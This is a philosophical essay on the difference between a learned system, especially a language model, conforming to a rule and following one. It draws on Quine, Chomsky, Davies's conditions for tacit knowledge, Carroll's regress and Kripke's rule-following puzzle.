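# Whether behaviour alone can show that a learned system follows a rule of reasoning

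## Conforming to a rule and following one

A system conforms to a rule when it behaves as the rule prescribes, whatever produces the behaviour. It follows the rule when it behaves that way because of the rule, and philosophers disagree about what "because of" requires. The modern argument started in the 1960s, over grammar. People speak English correctly without being able to write down its rules, and it was unclear whether they still know those rules. The question arises again for learned systems, which turn inputs into outputs in a way that comes from training and not from a programmer's instructions. The most familiar are language models, the programs behind chatbots.

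Suppose a user tells a language model that one member of a chess club came to a match in a suit of armour, and asks what the club's members are like. The model answers that they are eccentric. The user then asks about a town where one resident keeps a tiger, and a firm where one accountant went to prison. Each time, the model extends one member's striking feature to the whole group. After fifty such questions, the user might say that the model generalises from one case.

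To say that the model conforms to the rule of generalising from one case is to describe its fifty recorded answers and guess that the next will look similar. Writers who say that it *follows* the rule usually also mean that the answers come out this way for a shared reason, which the rule identifies. In that case, the pattern should hold for groups and features quite unlike those in the record, and changing whatever produces it should disturb all the answers together. Otherwise, the fifty answers may have a dozen unrelated causes, such as stock phrases about chess players or newspaper stories about crooked accountants, and the pattern could break anywhere.

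### Rules, heuristics and trained networks

A rule of reasoning is a general instruction for getting from some information to a conclusion. Modus ponens, for example, takes us from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off". If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that is easy to apply and right often enough to be useful, but it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The psychologists Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, cite one for sorting imaginary animals, which classes an animal as a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots.

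Generalising from one case is also a heuristic, and not always a bad one. A single sip is enough to establish that the sea is salty, because one mouthful of seawater is much like another. Chess players vary more, so generalising from one player to all of them is a hasty generalisation, the fallacy of concluding that a whole group has a feature from too few or unrepresentative members. Whether a system follows the rule is a separate question from whether the inference is good, since a system can faithfully follow a bad rule.

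Nobody writes rules into a neural network. The network is a large collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. At the start of training, the weights produce useless output. To train a language model, the training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The finished weights determine how the network processes any input. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the network has no separate store of rules to consult, and that single weights do not generally correspond to single rules, because what the network has learned is spread across many weights.

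Training of this kind rewards correct output, whatever that output is based on. Budding gives the example of an image classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. It labelled pictures of horses correctly, but it relied on a watermark that all the horse pictures in its training set happened to carry. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test results did not reveal the problem.

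### The planets and the motorist

The standard illustration of the difference between conforming to a rule and following one compares planets with a motorist. Newton's laws concisely describe the orbits of the planets, but the planets don't move by consulting those laws. A motorist who stops at a red light does so, on the ordinary explanation, because she knows the traffic code. Hahn and Chater use these examples to separate behaviour that a rule merely describes from rule-following proper, which for them requires that a representation of the rule causally affects the behaviour. They insist on this because any regularity can be worded as a rule, so without the causal requirement the term would be useless, since every falling stone would count as a rule-follower.

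Living creatures are harder to classify as conforming to a rule or following one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated physical equations that she doesn't need to know. It also quotes the philosopher Jay Rosenberg on a pigeon conditioned to peck at a key in certain circumstances. Rosenberg denies that the pigeon has learned to behave according to any rule, since to do that it would have to peck *because* the rule calls for pecking. The example raises a difficulty for the claim that learned systems follow rules, because conditioning looks much more like training a network than like teaching somebody the traffic code.

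Rosenberg's verdict rests on an argument that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in three steps. First, an agent follows a rule only if the rule helps explain what the agent does. Second, the rule helps explain this by being one of the causes. Third, the rule can be a cause only if the agent knows it or somehow has it present to mind. The third step is the easiest to doubt, because a creature with little or nothing present to mind might have a mechanism that is structured like a rule and works because of that structure.

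In *Upon Further Reflection* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2020), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner describes learner drivers who begin by following verbal instructions, flipping switches and pushing pedals as their teachers tell them to. The consequences of their actions gradually take over, and in skilled drivers "the rules no longer function". If Skinner was right, an experienced motorist braking at a red light may have more in common with the cyclist than with a learner driver. The motorist and the learner can both recite the code, and a traffic camera would record the same behaviour from each. So even knowing that a driver was taught a rule is not enough to establish whether the rule produces her behaviour now.

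### Quine's schoolboys

Philosophers of language mostly know the distinction in the form W. V. Quine gave it in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). Quine imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He stipulated that they are extensionally equivalent, meaning that both count exactly the same infinite set of sentences as grammatical. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. A grammar *fits* speech if it describes it correctly and *guides* speech if it helps cause it, so both grammars fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, though neither guides it.

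Quine wrote that a rule does not guide behaviour "unless the behaver knows the rule and can state it". He called this distinction between fitting and guiding flat-footed, but it gives an observer something to check. He accepted unconscious conformity so long as it meant only that behaviour fits a rule, as falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies. He distrusted the intermediate view, which he found in the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers, that ordinary speakers are guided by rules they cannot put into words.

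His challenge to that position concerned equivalent grammars. Ludlow (2011), in *The Philosophy of Generative Linguistics*, gives a pair small enough to check by hand. Both grammars have the same short list of nouns, names and verbs. One divides a sentence like "every dog sees some cat" into "every dog" and "sees some cat", as a school textbook would. The other divides it into "every dog sees" and "some cat". There are ten possible noun phrases, two verbs that take an object and two that do not, so both grammars yield the same 10 × 2 × 10 + 10 × 2 = 220 sentences. The challenge is to explain what it could mean to say that speakers unconsciously use one division and not the other.

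Quine argued that asking the speakers would not help, because the linguist would be asking which parts of a sentence are "real" before working out what makes a part real. He thought an appeal to simplicity would not support the claim about speakers' minds either. If every rival grammar were hopelessly complicated, linguists could choose the simplest one that fits without referring to the speaker's mind, so the claim has content only where there are rivals of comparable simplicity. He required that the difference between following one grammar and following an equivalent one show up in speakers' dispositions, their tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. These would have to go beyond the disposition to accept some sentences and reject others, since equivalent grammars never differ in which sentences they allow. Perhaps, he suggested, speakers would accept certain transformations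 of a sentence, or certain inferences from it, and refuse others. He allowed that an inquiry along those lines might convince him.

### Chomsky's reply and what is left of the dispute

Chomsky held that speakers must know the grammar of their language to speak or understand it, even if they cannot formulate it. In Ludlow's summary, his reply to Quine about equivalent grammars was that Quine had rediscovered underdetermination, an ordinary feature of science in which the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Physicists respond by looking for more evidence, and linguists can do the same. Because a grammar is a hypothesis about human psychology, it must also fit the evidence on how children acquire language, how brain damage impairs it and how people process sentences. If two grammars fit all of this evidence, linguists can choose between them on simplicity and the other usual grounds.

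Linguists of Chomsky's school also hold that a grammar must do more than yield the right strings of words. The string "Flying planes can be dangerous" can mean that piloting planes can be dangerous or that planes in flight can be, and Ludlow traces the two meanings to two different structures. Structure also affects where an adverb can go. "Flying planes can often be dangerous" is grammatical, but "Flying often planes can be dangerous" is not.

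Judgements that a sentence is ambiguous are the stronger evidence, because they go beyond accepting or rejecting the sentence, which is close to what Quine had asked for. The adverbs are weaker evidence, because a defender of the odd grammar could add clauses until it placed adverbs correctly too, and its only disadvantage would then be that it was less simple. Still, Ludlow reports that Quine eventually conceded the point about grammars, though not the parallel argument he had made about meanings.

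King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, describes a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms, and argues that the consensus is wrong. King prefers the philosopher Michael Devitt's approach because it accepts Quine's point without undermining generative grammar. Devitt separates the study of what speakers produce from the study of the competence behind it, assigns only the first to linguistics, and denies that the competence consists in a mental representation of grammatical rules. Smith (2006), in *Why We Still Need Knowledge of Language*, argues that Devitt has not made the case for that separation. Another complaint, which The Brains Blog's *Psychosyntax* traces to Quine and Stephen Stich, is that it is strange to call something knowledge if a person cannot learn, teach, say or recollect it.

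This dispute mixes two questions. The first is how evidence could favour one hypothesis about a hidden mechanism over another that predicts the same sentences. The second is what the mechanism must be like for the rule to guide the speaker, rather than just describe the mechanism well. Chomsky's reply deals much better with the first. Quine's own test gives an odd result for language models. Many of them can state almost any rule of reasoning on request, which meets half of his requirement, but this doesn't show whether the rule causes their behaviour, which is the other half.

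### Three grades of having a rule

Budding, following the philosopher Martin Davies, distinguishes three grades of relation between a system and a rule. The weakest is conformity, which requires only that inputs and outputs match the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform to "pointy ears, cat; floppy ears, dog". If ears and pupils always go together in the pictures, it may equally conform to "slitted pupils, cat; round pupils, dog". Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would rule out one of them. But as Budding notes, the remaining rule is still only a description of what the network does. It does not identify what inside the network produces the behaviour, or what an engineer would need to alter to change it.

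Explicit representation is the strongest grade, in which a stored or written state expresses the rule and the system consults it when it acts. In the expert systems of earlier artificial intelligence, for example, programmers filled a knowledge base with statements, and the program retrieved the relevant one. A question-answering program of this type returns "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France because its knowledge base contains a statement that Paris is the capital.

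Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between merely conforming to the rule and having it written in the system. The system contains no written rule, but the rule matches a causal structure that produces the behaviour. An observer has to work out the rule by interpretation, but attributing it to the system still supports predictions about what will happen if someone interferes with that structure. Researchers disagree about whether tacit knowledge is enough for following a rule. Hahn and Chater deny that a system follows modus ponens merely because its procedures have the inference built in. They are criticising Edward Smith and colleagues, who in 1992 credited such a system with following an "implicit" rule.

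The model that called the chess club eccentric could belong to any of the three grades. It merely conforms if its answers fit the rule of generalising from one case but it meets neither of the conditions for the other two grades. It has an explicit representation if a state that spells out the rule helps produce its answers. It has tacit knowledge if nothing spells out the rule but a single mechanism produces its answers about the club, the town and the firm.

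## Explicit and tacit representation of a rule

A system that represents a rule explicitly consults that rule. Hahn and Chater described what consulting a rule might involve, to distinguish it from comparing a new case with remembered ones, which can produce very similar behaviour.

### Matching a case to a stored rule

In their example, a system represents an unfamiliar animal as large, brown and furry, with teeth and a bark. The system could classify the animal using the stored conditional "if something barks and is furry, it is a dog". It would check that the animal meets both conditions, then label it a dog. Alternatively, the system could search a store of past animals with their labels, find the one most like the new animal, and copy its label.

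Both methods match the new animal to something in memory, but Hahn and Chater point out two differences. An animal either meets the rule's conditions or doesn't, whereas resemblance comes in degrees. The rule is also more abstract than the description of the new animal because it mentions only barking and fur, while the descriptions of the stored animals are as detailed as the new one. On their account, a process is rule-based if it strictly matches a case to a more abstract stored representation. A rule is more abstract than a case if everything that fits the case's description also meets the rule's condition, and some other things meet it too. A rule as detailed as the case would cover that case at most, so a system containing only such rules would just store cases and couldn't classify anything new.

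The definition depends on how a system uses a representation. Suppose a system has stored the information that monkeys like bananas. If it meets a new monkey and concludes that this one likes bananas, it has used the information as a rule. If it meets a gorilla and concludes that gorillas like bananas because they resemble monkeys, it has used the same information in a similarity comparison. So an engineer who found the sentence "one member shows what the group is like" in a language model would still have to find out how the model uses it.

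Hahn and Chater conclude that standard neural networks neither apply rules nor compare cases for similarity. They mean networks trained by back-propagation, the usual method of working out how to adjust each weight. Applying a rule and comparing cases both require matching the input against a stored representation, and Hahn and Chater find nothing in these networks that could serve as one. The network keeps no record of its past inputs, and although it stores weights, it doesn't match the input against them. Activation flows through the network, and the output is a complicated function of the input and the weights. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, but this doesn't require the network to compare them, just as similar rocks make similar splashes without the water comparing the rocks.

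One part of this verdict applies less well to current language models than to the networks of the 1990s. A unit in a network multiplies each number in its input by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. Hahn and Chater argue that this sum, the inner product, measures how similar the input is to the weights only if all inputs have the same length, in the geometrical sense. If the weights are (1, 1), for example, the identical input (1, 1) gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, while the much less similar input (3, 0) gives 3 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 3. This was a good objection for the networks of the 1990s, but current language models usually rescale the numbers to a roughly standard length before each layer, which removes much of the problem. Some of what goes on inside them may therefore count as similarity comparison by Hahn and Chater's test. It still wouldn't count as applying a rule, because the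 match would be a matter of degree.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Could an engineer avoid all this by building a reasoning system in which every rule is explicit? A dialogue from 1895 gives a reason to think not. In it, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
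- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them, and it challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees to grant C once Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles then says that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, and that somebody who failed to see its truth might accept A, B and C and still not accept Z. So Achilles writes down D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D and asks what happens if it still refuses Z. Achilles protests that logic would then force it to accept Z, and the Tortoise has him write that down too, as E. When the narrator returns some months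 later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

Lander University's *A Commentary on "Achilles and the Tortoise"* gives the usual moral that a rule of inference cannot be treated as one more premise. If it were, the argument would need a second rule to get from the enlarged set of premises to the conclusion, then a third, and so on.

Rules in a computer's database are like the entries in Achilles' notebook. Suppose a database contains "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet". The program won't conclude that the streets are wet until some part of it combines the two. A programmer could add the sentence "whenever you have a conditional and its first half, add its second half", but the program would then need a way to apply it. In a working system, some part of the program draws the conclusion without looking up how to do it.

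Carroll's regress means that explicit representation can't be what makes every step of a piece of reasoning an instance of following a rule. Hahn and Chater can accept this, because they wanted to say when a process is rule-based and are content for the step that applies the rule to be a mere procedure. The regress doesn't determine which rule has to be built in. Modus ponens itself could be explicit if some other procedure applied it, and the dog rule can be fully explicit.

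### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

That answer is harder to accept for people, because people who draw a conclusion seem to do more than undergo a built-in transition. To explain what more they do, the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Hlobil quotes this "Taking Condition" in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference* (2014). In Boghossian's example, as Wright (2012) recounts it, somebody remembers that it rained last night, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that they are wet.

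Boghossian adapted the logician Gottlob Frege's definition of inference. In Boghossian's version, to infer a conclusion from a premise is to judge the conclusion true because one takes the presumed truth of the premise to support it. The words "presumed" and "takes" allow for false premises and bad reasoning, respectively. Wright suspects that this definition describes coming to a conclusion, not inference in general. For instance, a detective can work out what would follow if the butler were lying without yet judging any of it true.

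The condition is meant to exclude cases in which one belief merely triggers another. If an old association makes someone think of wet streets whenever she thinks of rain, she may end up with the right belief about the streets, but she hasn't reasoned her way to it. Likewise, on this view, someone who meets one eccentric chess player and decides that the whole club is eccentric has generalised only if she takes that player as evidence about the others, whether or not he is good evidence.

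It is much less clear what the taking is. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, it looks a lot like C in Achilles' notebook. The thinker now believes that it rained, that the streets are wet if it rained, and that these two facts support the conclusion that the streets are wet. If she infers the conclusion from all three beliefs, the Taking Condition requires a fourth, that the three together support it, and so on. Her belief about support might instead play some role other than that of a premise, but Boghossian's defenders then have to explain that role, since the condition was meant to exclude beliefs that simply cause the conclusion. Critics also object that the condition makes inference too intellectual, because small children draw conclusions without thinking about what supports what.

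In a later paper, Boghossian sorts inferences into grades and places the rain example below full-blown reasoning, at "inference 1.5". The conclusion seems to arrive immediately and automatically. The thinker doesn't appear to ask herself whether the premises support it, or to be in a taking state, although an adult could have such thoughts. He grades children's inference lower still, at 1.25. This is a significant concession, because the example he had used to introduce inference no longer clearly meets his own condition for it.

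Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that the condition is coherent but thinks it cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge we ordinarily credit ourselves with gaining by inference, and he argues that we can understand inference without it. Hlobil would also stop using the condition to test theories of inference. He would instead ask whether a theory can explain what is wrong with saying "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so". The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed a similar oddity in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which is odd to say even though both halves could be true.

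Other philosophers keep the requirement that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion, but weaken it. Some treat this taking as part of believing the premises rather than a separate belief. Others say it is implicit in any transition between thoughts that is guided by a rule built into the mind's architecture. The regress doesn't arise on this last view, because the built-in rule isn't a premise, but the view needs an account of when a built-in mechanism amounts to a rule.

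### Modus ponens as a built-in procedure

Edward Smith, Christopher Langston and Richard Nisbett were concerned only with following rules, but they were willing to say that a system follows modus ponens even if the rule is "only implemented in the hardware" and is essentially a description of how a built-in processor works. Hahn and Chater, who quote that phrase, reject their "implicit" rules.

Hahn and Chater test this claim on production systems, programs made up of many if–then rules, each applied when its condition is satisfied. If one of the rules is "if it barks and is furry, label it a dog", the program will label a furry, barking animal a dog. It has gone from a conditional and its "if" part to its "then" part, as modus ponens prescribes. Because the program contains a representation of the dog rule but not of modus ponens, Hahn and Chater conclude that it follows the dog rule and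 merely conforms to modus ponens. They argue that if having a rule built in were enough to count as following it, the planets would be rule-followers too.

But a production system differs from the planets even without written rules. Its states represent animals and their features, while a planet's position doesn't represent anything. And if a single mechanism takes every conditional in the program from its "if" part to its "then" part, damaging that mechanism would disrupt all of them at once. Someone who required both features could accept that the program follows modus ponens and still deny that the planets follow any rule. This claim is stricter than the one Hahn and Chater's argument works against, which is that any built-in regularity counts as following a rule. They could still object that this standard is much easier to meet than the one the motorist meets when she obeys the traffic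 code. After Carroll, though, it is hard to hold every rule of inference to the motorist's standard, since some steps have to happen without consulting anything.

### Ten names and ten predicates

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans worked out an intermediate standard of this kind for the meanings of sentences. He was replying to Crispin Wright's version of Quine's challenge about equivalent grammars, as Johnson and Lepore explain in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence* (2004).

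Evans's example is a language with ten names and ten predicates. A sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. Suppose that the name *a* stands for John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so that *Fa* means that John is bald. A theory of meaning for the language is a set of axioms from which the meanings of all the sentences follow. The simplest such theory is a list of 100 axioms, one for each sentence, with no mention of names or predicates. A compositional theory, which derives the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts, has only 21. Ten axioms specify what the names stand for, ten specify what the predicates mean, and the last is that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property the predicate expresses.

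Both theories assign the same meanings to the same hundred sentences. A tester who asks speakers what each sentence means could never tell from the answers which theory, if either, describes what goes on inside the speakers.

Wright (1986) distinguishes two accounts of what it would mean for a speaker to have tacit knowledge of an axiom. The axiom might give the content of something the speaker implicitly believes, or it might describe the speaker's disposition to form beliefs about what sentences mean. Evans took the second view, and he understood a disposition as having a single underlying state that causes the speaker's responses. A speaker who fits the list theory would have a hundred such states, one for each sentence, while a speaker who fits the compositional theory would have one for each word, which would help cause the responses to all ten sentences containing that word.

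So the two kinds of speaker should learn differently. Suppose speakers of both kinds have mastered nine of the names and all ten predicates, and are then told that *Fj*, which contains the tenth name, *j*, means that Harry is bald. The compositional speakers already know what *F* contributes, so they can work out that *j* stands for Harry and understand the other nine sentences about him without further lessons. The list speakers have learned only one sentence and still need to be taught the other nine.

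The two kinds of speaker should also lose understanding differently. If a brain injury destroys a compositional speaker's understanding of the name *a*, the speaker will stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. A list speaker could lose *Fa* alone and still understand every other sentence about John and every other sentence about baldness. As Johnson and Lepore report, Evans added a third kind of evidence, from the structure that speakers perceive in a sentence. He thought the best evidence would be a causal explanation of comprehension, presumably in terms of the brain. Once we had that, he said, we could "simply see" which theory was correct.

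Davies extended the argument with a third theory, which has no axiom for combining names and predicates. Instead, each predicate axiom does the combining. Under the axiom for *F*, for example, a name followed by *F* makes a true sentence if the thing named is bald. This theory has 20 axioms instead of 21, and Davies asked in the title of a 1987 paper whether a five per cent difference can matter. He argued that the two theories predict different patterns of revision. If a single state combines names with predicates, changing it should affect all hundred sentences at once, whereas if each predicate does its own combining, the same change would have to happen ten times.

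All of this evidence comes from watching speakers change, so a record of answers from a speaker who has stopped changing doesn't contain it. The evidence can also mislead. Johnson and Lepore mention a thought experiment of Davies's in which it does, and others are easy to construct. Suppose a list speaker's brain has a mechanism that plays no part in understanding sentences but deletes every entry containing *a* whenever one of them is damaged. She would lose all her sentences about John together, just as a compositional speaker would, even though she understands each of them through a separate entry.

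Evans didn't think that states like these were beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reason with the example of a woman who believes that a pot of soup contains cyanide. Depending on what else she believes and wants, she might refuse the soup, warn her friends about it or serve it to her enemies. The state that underlies a speaker's grasp of the name *a*, by contrast, only helps her interpret sentences. Davies added in 1989 that tacit knowledge also differs from ordinary knowledge in that people can't bring it to consciousness and needn't have an ordinary grasp of the concepts involved. So even if a language model tacitly knew the rule of generalising from one case, it might not believe that one case is enough, and it might condemn the practice if asked directly.

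### Davies's three conditions

Davies turned Evans's idea into a set of conditions for any system that produces outputs from inputs, including neural networks. Budding explains these conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. Its inputs are prompts such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "The Brandenburg Gate is located in", its only outputs are "Paris" and "Berlin", and it always picks the right one. It therefore conforms to the rule that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it must meet three conditions to have tacit knowledge of that rule.

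The first, *semantic description*, requires the inputs and outputs to represent something. The network meets this requirement because its prompts and answers are made of words, which refer to cities and landmarks by convention. The planets do not meet it, which deals with Hahn and Chater's worry about Newton's laws.

The main condition is *causal systematicity*. When many different prompts about the Eiffel Tower lead to the answer "Paris", Davies asks whether there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of those cases. A network could instead have memorised every prompt separately, with its own route to the answer, like Evans's list speaker. It would give the same answers as a network with a common factor, but altering the common factor would change every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised route would change only one.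 Daniel Dennett described a chess program that keeps bringing its queen out early, though nothing in its code specifies this. The program would fail the condition if each of those moves had a separate cause.

Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern. A network might use a single mechanism to answer all questions about the Eiffel Tower but have no common mechanism for different landmarks. Likewise, a mechanism that produced generalisations only about chess clubs would amount, at best, to tacit knowledge of a narrower rule than the rule of generalising from one case.

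Davies's third condition, *syntactic structure*, is that inputs of the same kind must share a property that the network can detect and that sends them all to the common factor. He does not use the term to refer to grammar. In the toy network, the property might be the activity of a unit that is active whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. Without such a property, nothing would explain how these prompts all reach the same mechanism.

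Davies thought that many neural networks lack the causal systematicity that tacit knowledge requires. These networks use distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units stands for a thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The pattern for a word can shift with its context. In Budding's example, a network may represent coffee one way in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different way in "a cup of coffee". Davies reasoned that if no single pattern is present whenever coffee comes up, then inputs about coffee share no property that ensures they go through the same mechanism, as causal systematicity requires.

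The observation that the patterns differ is not enough to support this argument. Two patterns can differ in many units and still agree in a few, and a later unit might respond to just those few. Critics have also pointed out that the criterion classes distributed networks with look-up tables, which store a separate answer for each input, even though such networks can often handle new inputs and a look-up table can't.

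### Nearness in place of a shared property

Budding argues that Davies's third condition is too strict for language models, and proposes a weaker one. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so Budding describes the embedding layer as a "semantic categorizer". She argues that inputs about the Eiffel Tower don't all need to share one identical property, because the model places them near one another and can therefore recognise them and process them through a shared mechanism. She finds indirect support in experiments where researchers edited a fact inside a model and the change carried over to paraphrases, though she grants that it is difficult to confirm that the pathways are identical.

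The weaker condition may be unnecessary for the first layer of a standard language model. This layer looks up each word, or fragment of a word, in a table, so it retrieves the same vector for "coffee" in both of Budding's phrases. Later layers add information from the surrounding words. The first layer therefore provides exactly the shared property that Davies asked for in the case of single words, but it doesn't provide one for meanings. "The Eiffel Tower" and "the iron landmark of the 1889 World's Fair" have hardly a word in common, so if the model treats them alike, later layers must have given them similar vectors. In those layers, nearness between vectors would have to take the place of a shared property.

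Nearness alone is not enough, because two inputs can be close together and still be processed differently. For example, a unit might subtract the second number of its input from the first and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0) are only about 0.14 apart, but the first gives 0.1 and the second gives 0. The input (10.0, 9.9) is more than 12 away from the first and also gives 0.1. The unit processes an input according to which side of a boundary it falls on, and nearby inputs can fall on opposite sides. Units of roughly this kind are common in neural networks.

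Nearness also does not sort things into kinds. If *x* is near *y* and *y* is near *z*, *x* may still be far from *z*, so a group has no obvious boundary. And things that need to be distinguished are often near each other. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" tend to be close because the words appear in much the same contexts. The same is probably true of "Paris" and "Berlin", which the toy network has to distinguish.

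The mismatch is worse for a rule of reasoning. A question about one chess player in a suit of armour is closer in topic to a question about a survey of forty chess players than to one about a tiger in a small town. But the rule of generalising from one case applies to the armour and tiger questions, and not to the survey question. To follow the rule, a model would have to detect that there is only one case, whatever the case is about.

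A better candidate for Davies's shared property is falling within a particular region of the space, which is compatible with most of what Budding wants. Suppose that all inputs about the Eiffel Tower fall within one region, and that a later part of the network responds in the same way to anything in that region. These inputs then share exactly the same property, even if no two of them have the same vector. This property also determines what happens to them next, which is what the third condition was for. Davies's argument from the shifting patterns for coffee doesn't exclude this, since the patterns could shift without leaving the region.

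The region has to be more than a label for the inputs that produce the same output, or every network would pass. Hahn and Chater similarly object to calling things similar just because a system generalises over them, because a similarity inferred from the generalisation can't explain it. Researchers would have to identify the region without relying on the shared output, use it to predict how the network will treat untried inputs, and show that moving an input out of the region changes the answer.

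A system can also treat nearby inputs alike by storing examples and answering each new question as it answered the most similar old one. Budding's weakened condition therefore can't distinguish tacit knowledge of a rule from this exemplar-based generalisation, which uses no abstract rule. That distinction has to come from causal systematicity, for which Budding relies on the editing experiments. She calls their evidence preliminary, partly because some edits didn't carry over to paraphrases and others affected unrelated answers. The experiments also concerned single facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. One mechanism behind every answer about the Eiffel Tower would be good evidence for tacit knowledge of where it is, but a model could have thousands of such mechanisms and still have no common factor behind its generalisations from one case.

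## Why a finite record of behaviour fits many rules

Davies's common factor is inside the system, but most people who use a language model see only their questions and its answers. We can use a small example to count the rules such a record leaves open. Suppose questions to the model differ in only four yes/no features: whether they describe only one member of a group, whether that member is striking, whether the group consists of people, and whether it is small. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of question. For each kind, the model either generalises to the group or doesn't. If a rule gives one answer for each kind, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules.

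A tester who has tried 12 of the 16 kinds can discard nearly all of these rules. But the answer for each of the four untried kinds could still be yes or no, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit everything the tester has seen. For any untried kind, eight of those rules predict that the model will generalise and eight predict that it won't, so the record doesn't favour either prediction. A tester who expects one of them is relying on a further assumption, such as that the size of the group makes no difference.

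Testing the last four kinds of question would leave only one rule, if the tester has listed every feature that matters. If the language of the question also matters and every test was in English, 16 kinds of question in other languages remain untested, and 65,536 rules still fit. Even a record of the system's output for every possible input would show only what the system does, not how it does it, because different methods can produce the same outputs.

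### Plus, quus and grue

The philosopher Saul Kripke used a surplus of this kind to raise a puzzle about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, "quus":

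- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, but he asks what fact about you makes it true that "plus" meant the sum. He lets you cite anything about your behaviour or your mind, and assumes your memory is perfect. You might say that you learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the total. He will reply that perhaps by "count" you meant "quount", which works differently for large heaps. Any rule you cite to settle how to apply the previous rule must itself be applied, as with Achilles and the Tortoise.

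Nelson Goodman had earlier invented a predicate built in the same way. An object is grue if it is green before some time *t* and blue afterwards. If *t* is still to come, every green emerald seen so far also fits the description "grue". A thousand green emeralds then seem to support both the prediction that the next one will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* calls this result absurd.

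Ordinary doubt about induction, which goes back to David Hume, concerns whether the past is any guide to the future. Someone who is sure that it is still faces Goodman's riddle, because she has to decide whether to expect more green or more grue. Kripke's puzzle would remain even if she knew the colour of everything that will ever exist. Hacking, in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* (1993), quotes Kripke's distinction between the two. Goodman asks why we shouldn't predict that grass will go on being grue, whereas Kripke asks who is to say that I didn't mean grue by "green" in the past, so that I should now call the sky "green" and not the grass.

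Both puzzles apply to a language model. Goodman's concerns what the model will do with questions nobody has tried. If its weights are fixed and it always picks its most probable answer, its answer to every input is determined, and a tester can discover these answers one input at a time. Kripke's concerns which of the model's answers are mistakes. A complete table of answers wouldn't settle that, because an answer is a mistake only relative to a rule.

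### Dispositions

The most discussed reply to Kripke is that you meant plus because of how you were disposed to answer. You had never worked out 68 + 57, but you would have said 125, and somebody who meant quus would have said 5.

Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. If we redefine quus so that it departs from plus only for those numbers, your dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn answered that ordinary objects also have dispositions for situations they will never be in. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Boghossian's response that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas a person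 who could add those numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion.

Mistakes are a further problem for the view that a person's dispositions determine what she means. Smith never carries when she adds, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. On that view, she means a function without carrying and 28 is correct, although we would like to say that she means plus and gets it wrong. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only stable dispositions in normal conditions count, when the adder is sober, rested and clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Warren's description of normal conditions would have to exclude every quus-like function she might mean, and that it is hard to see how it could do this without assuming that she means plus. Warren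 could answer that meaning plus is just having a stable disposition to give sums, so there is nothing else to exclude. But this answer doesn't cover Smith, who fails to carry even when she is wide awake.

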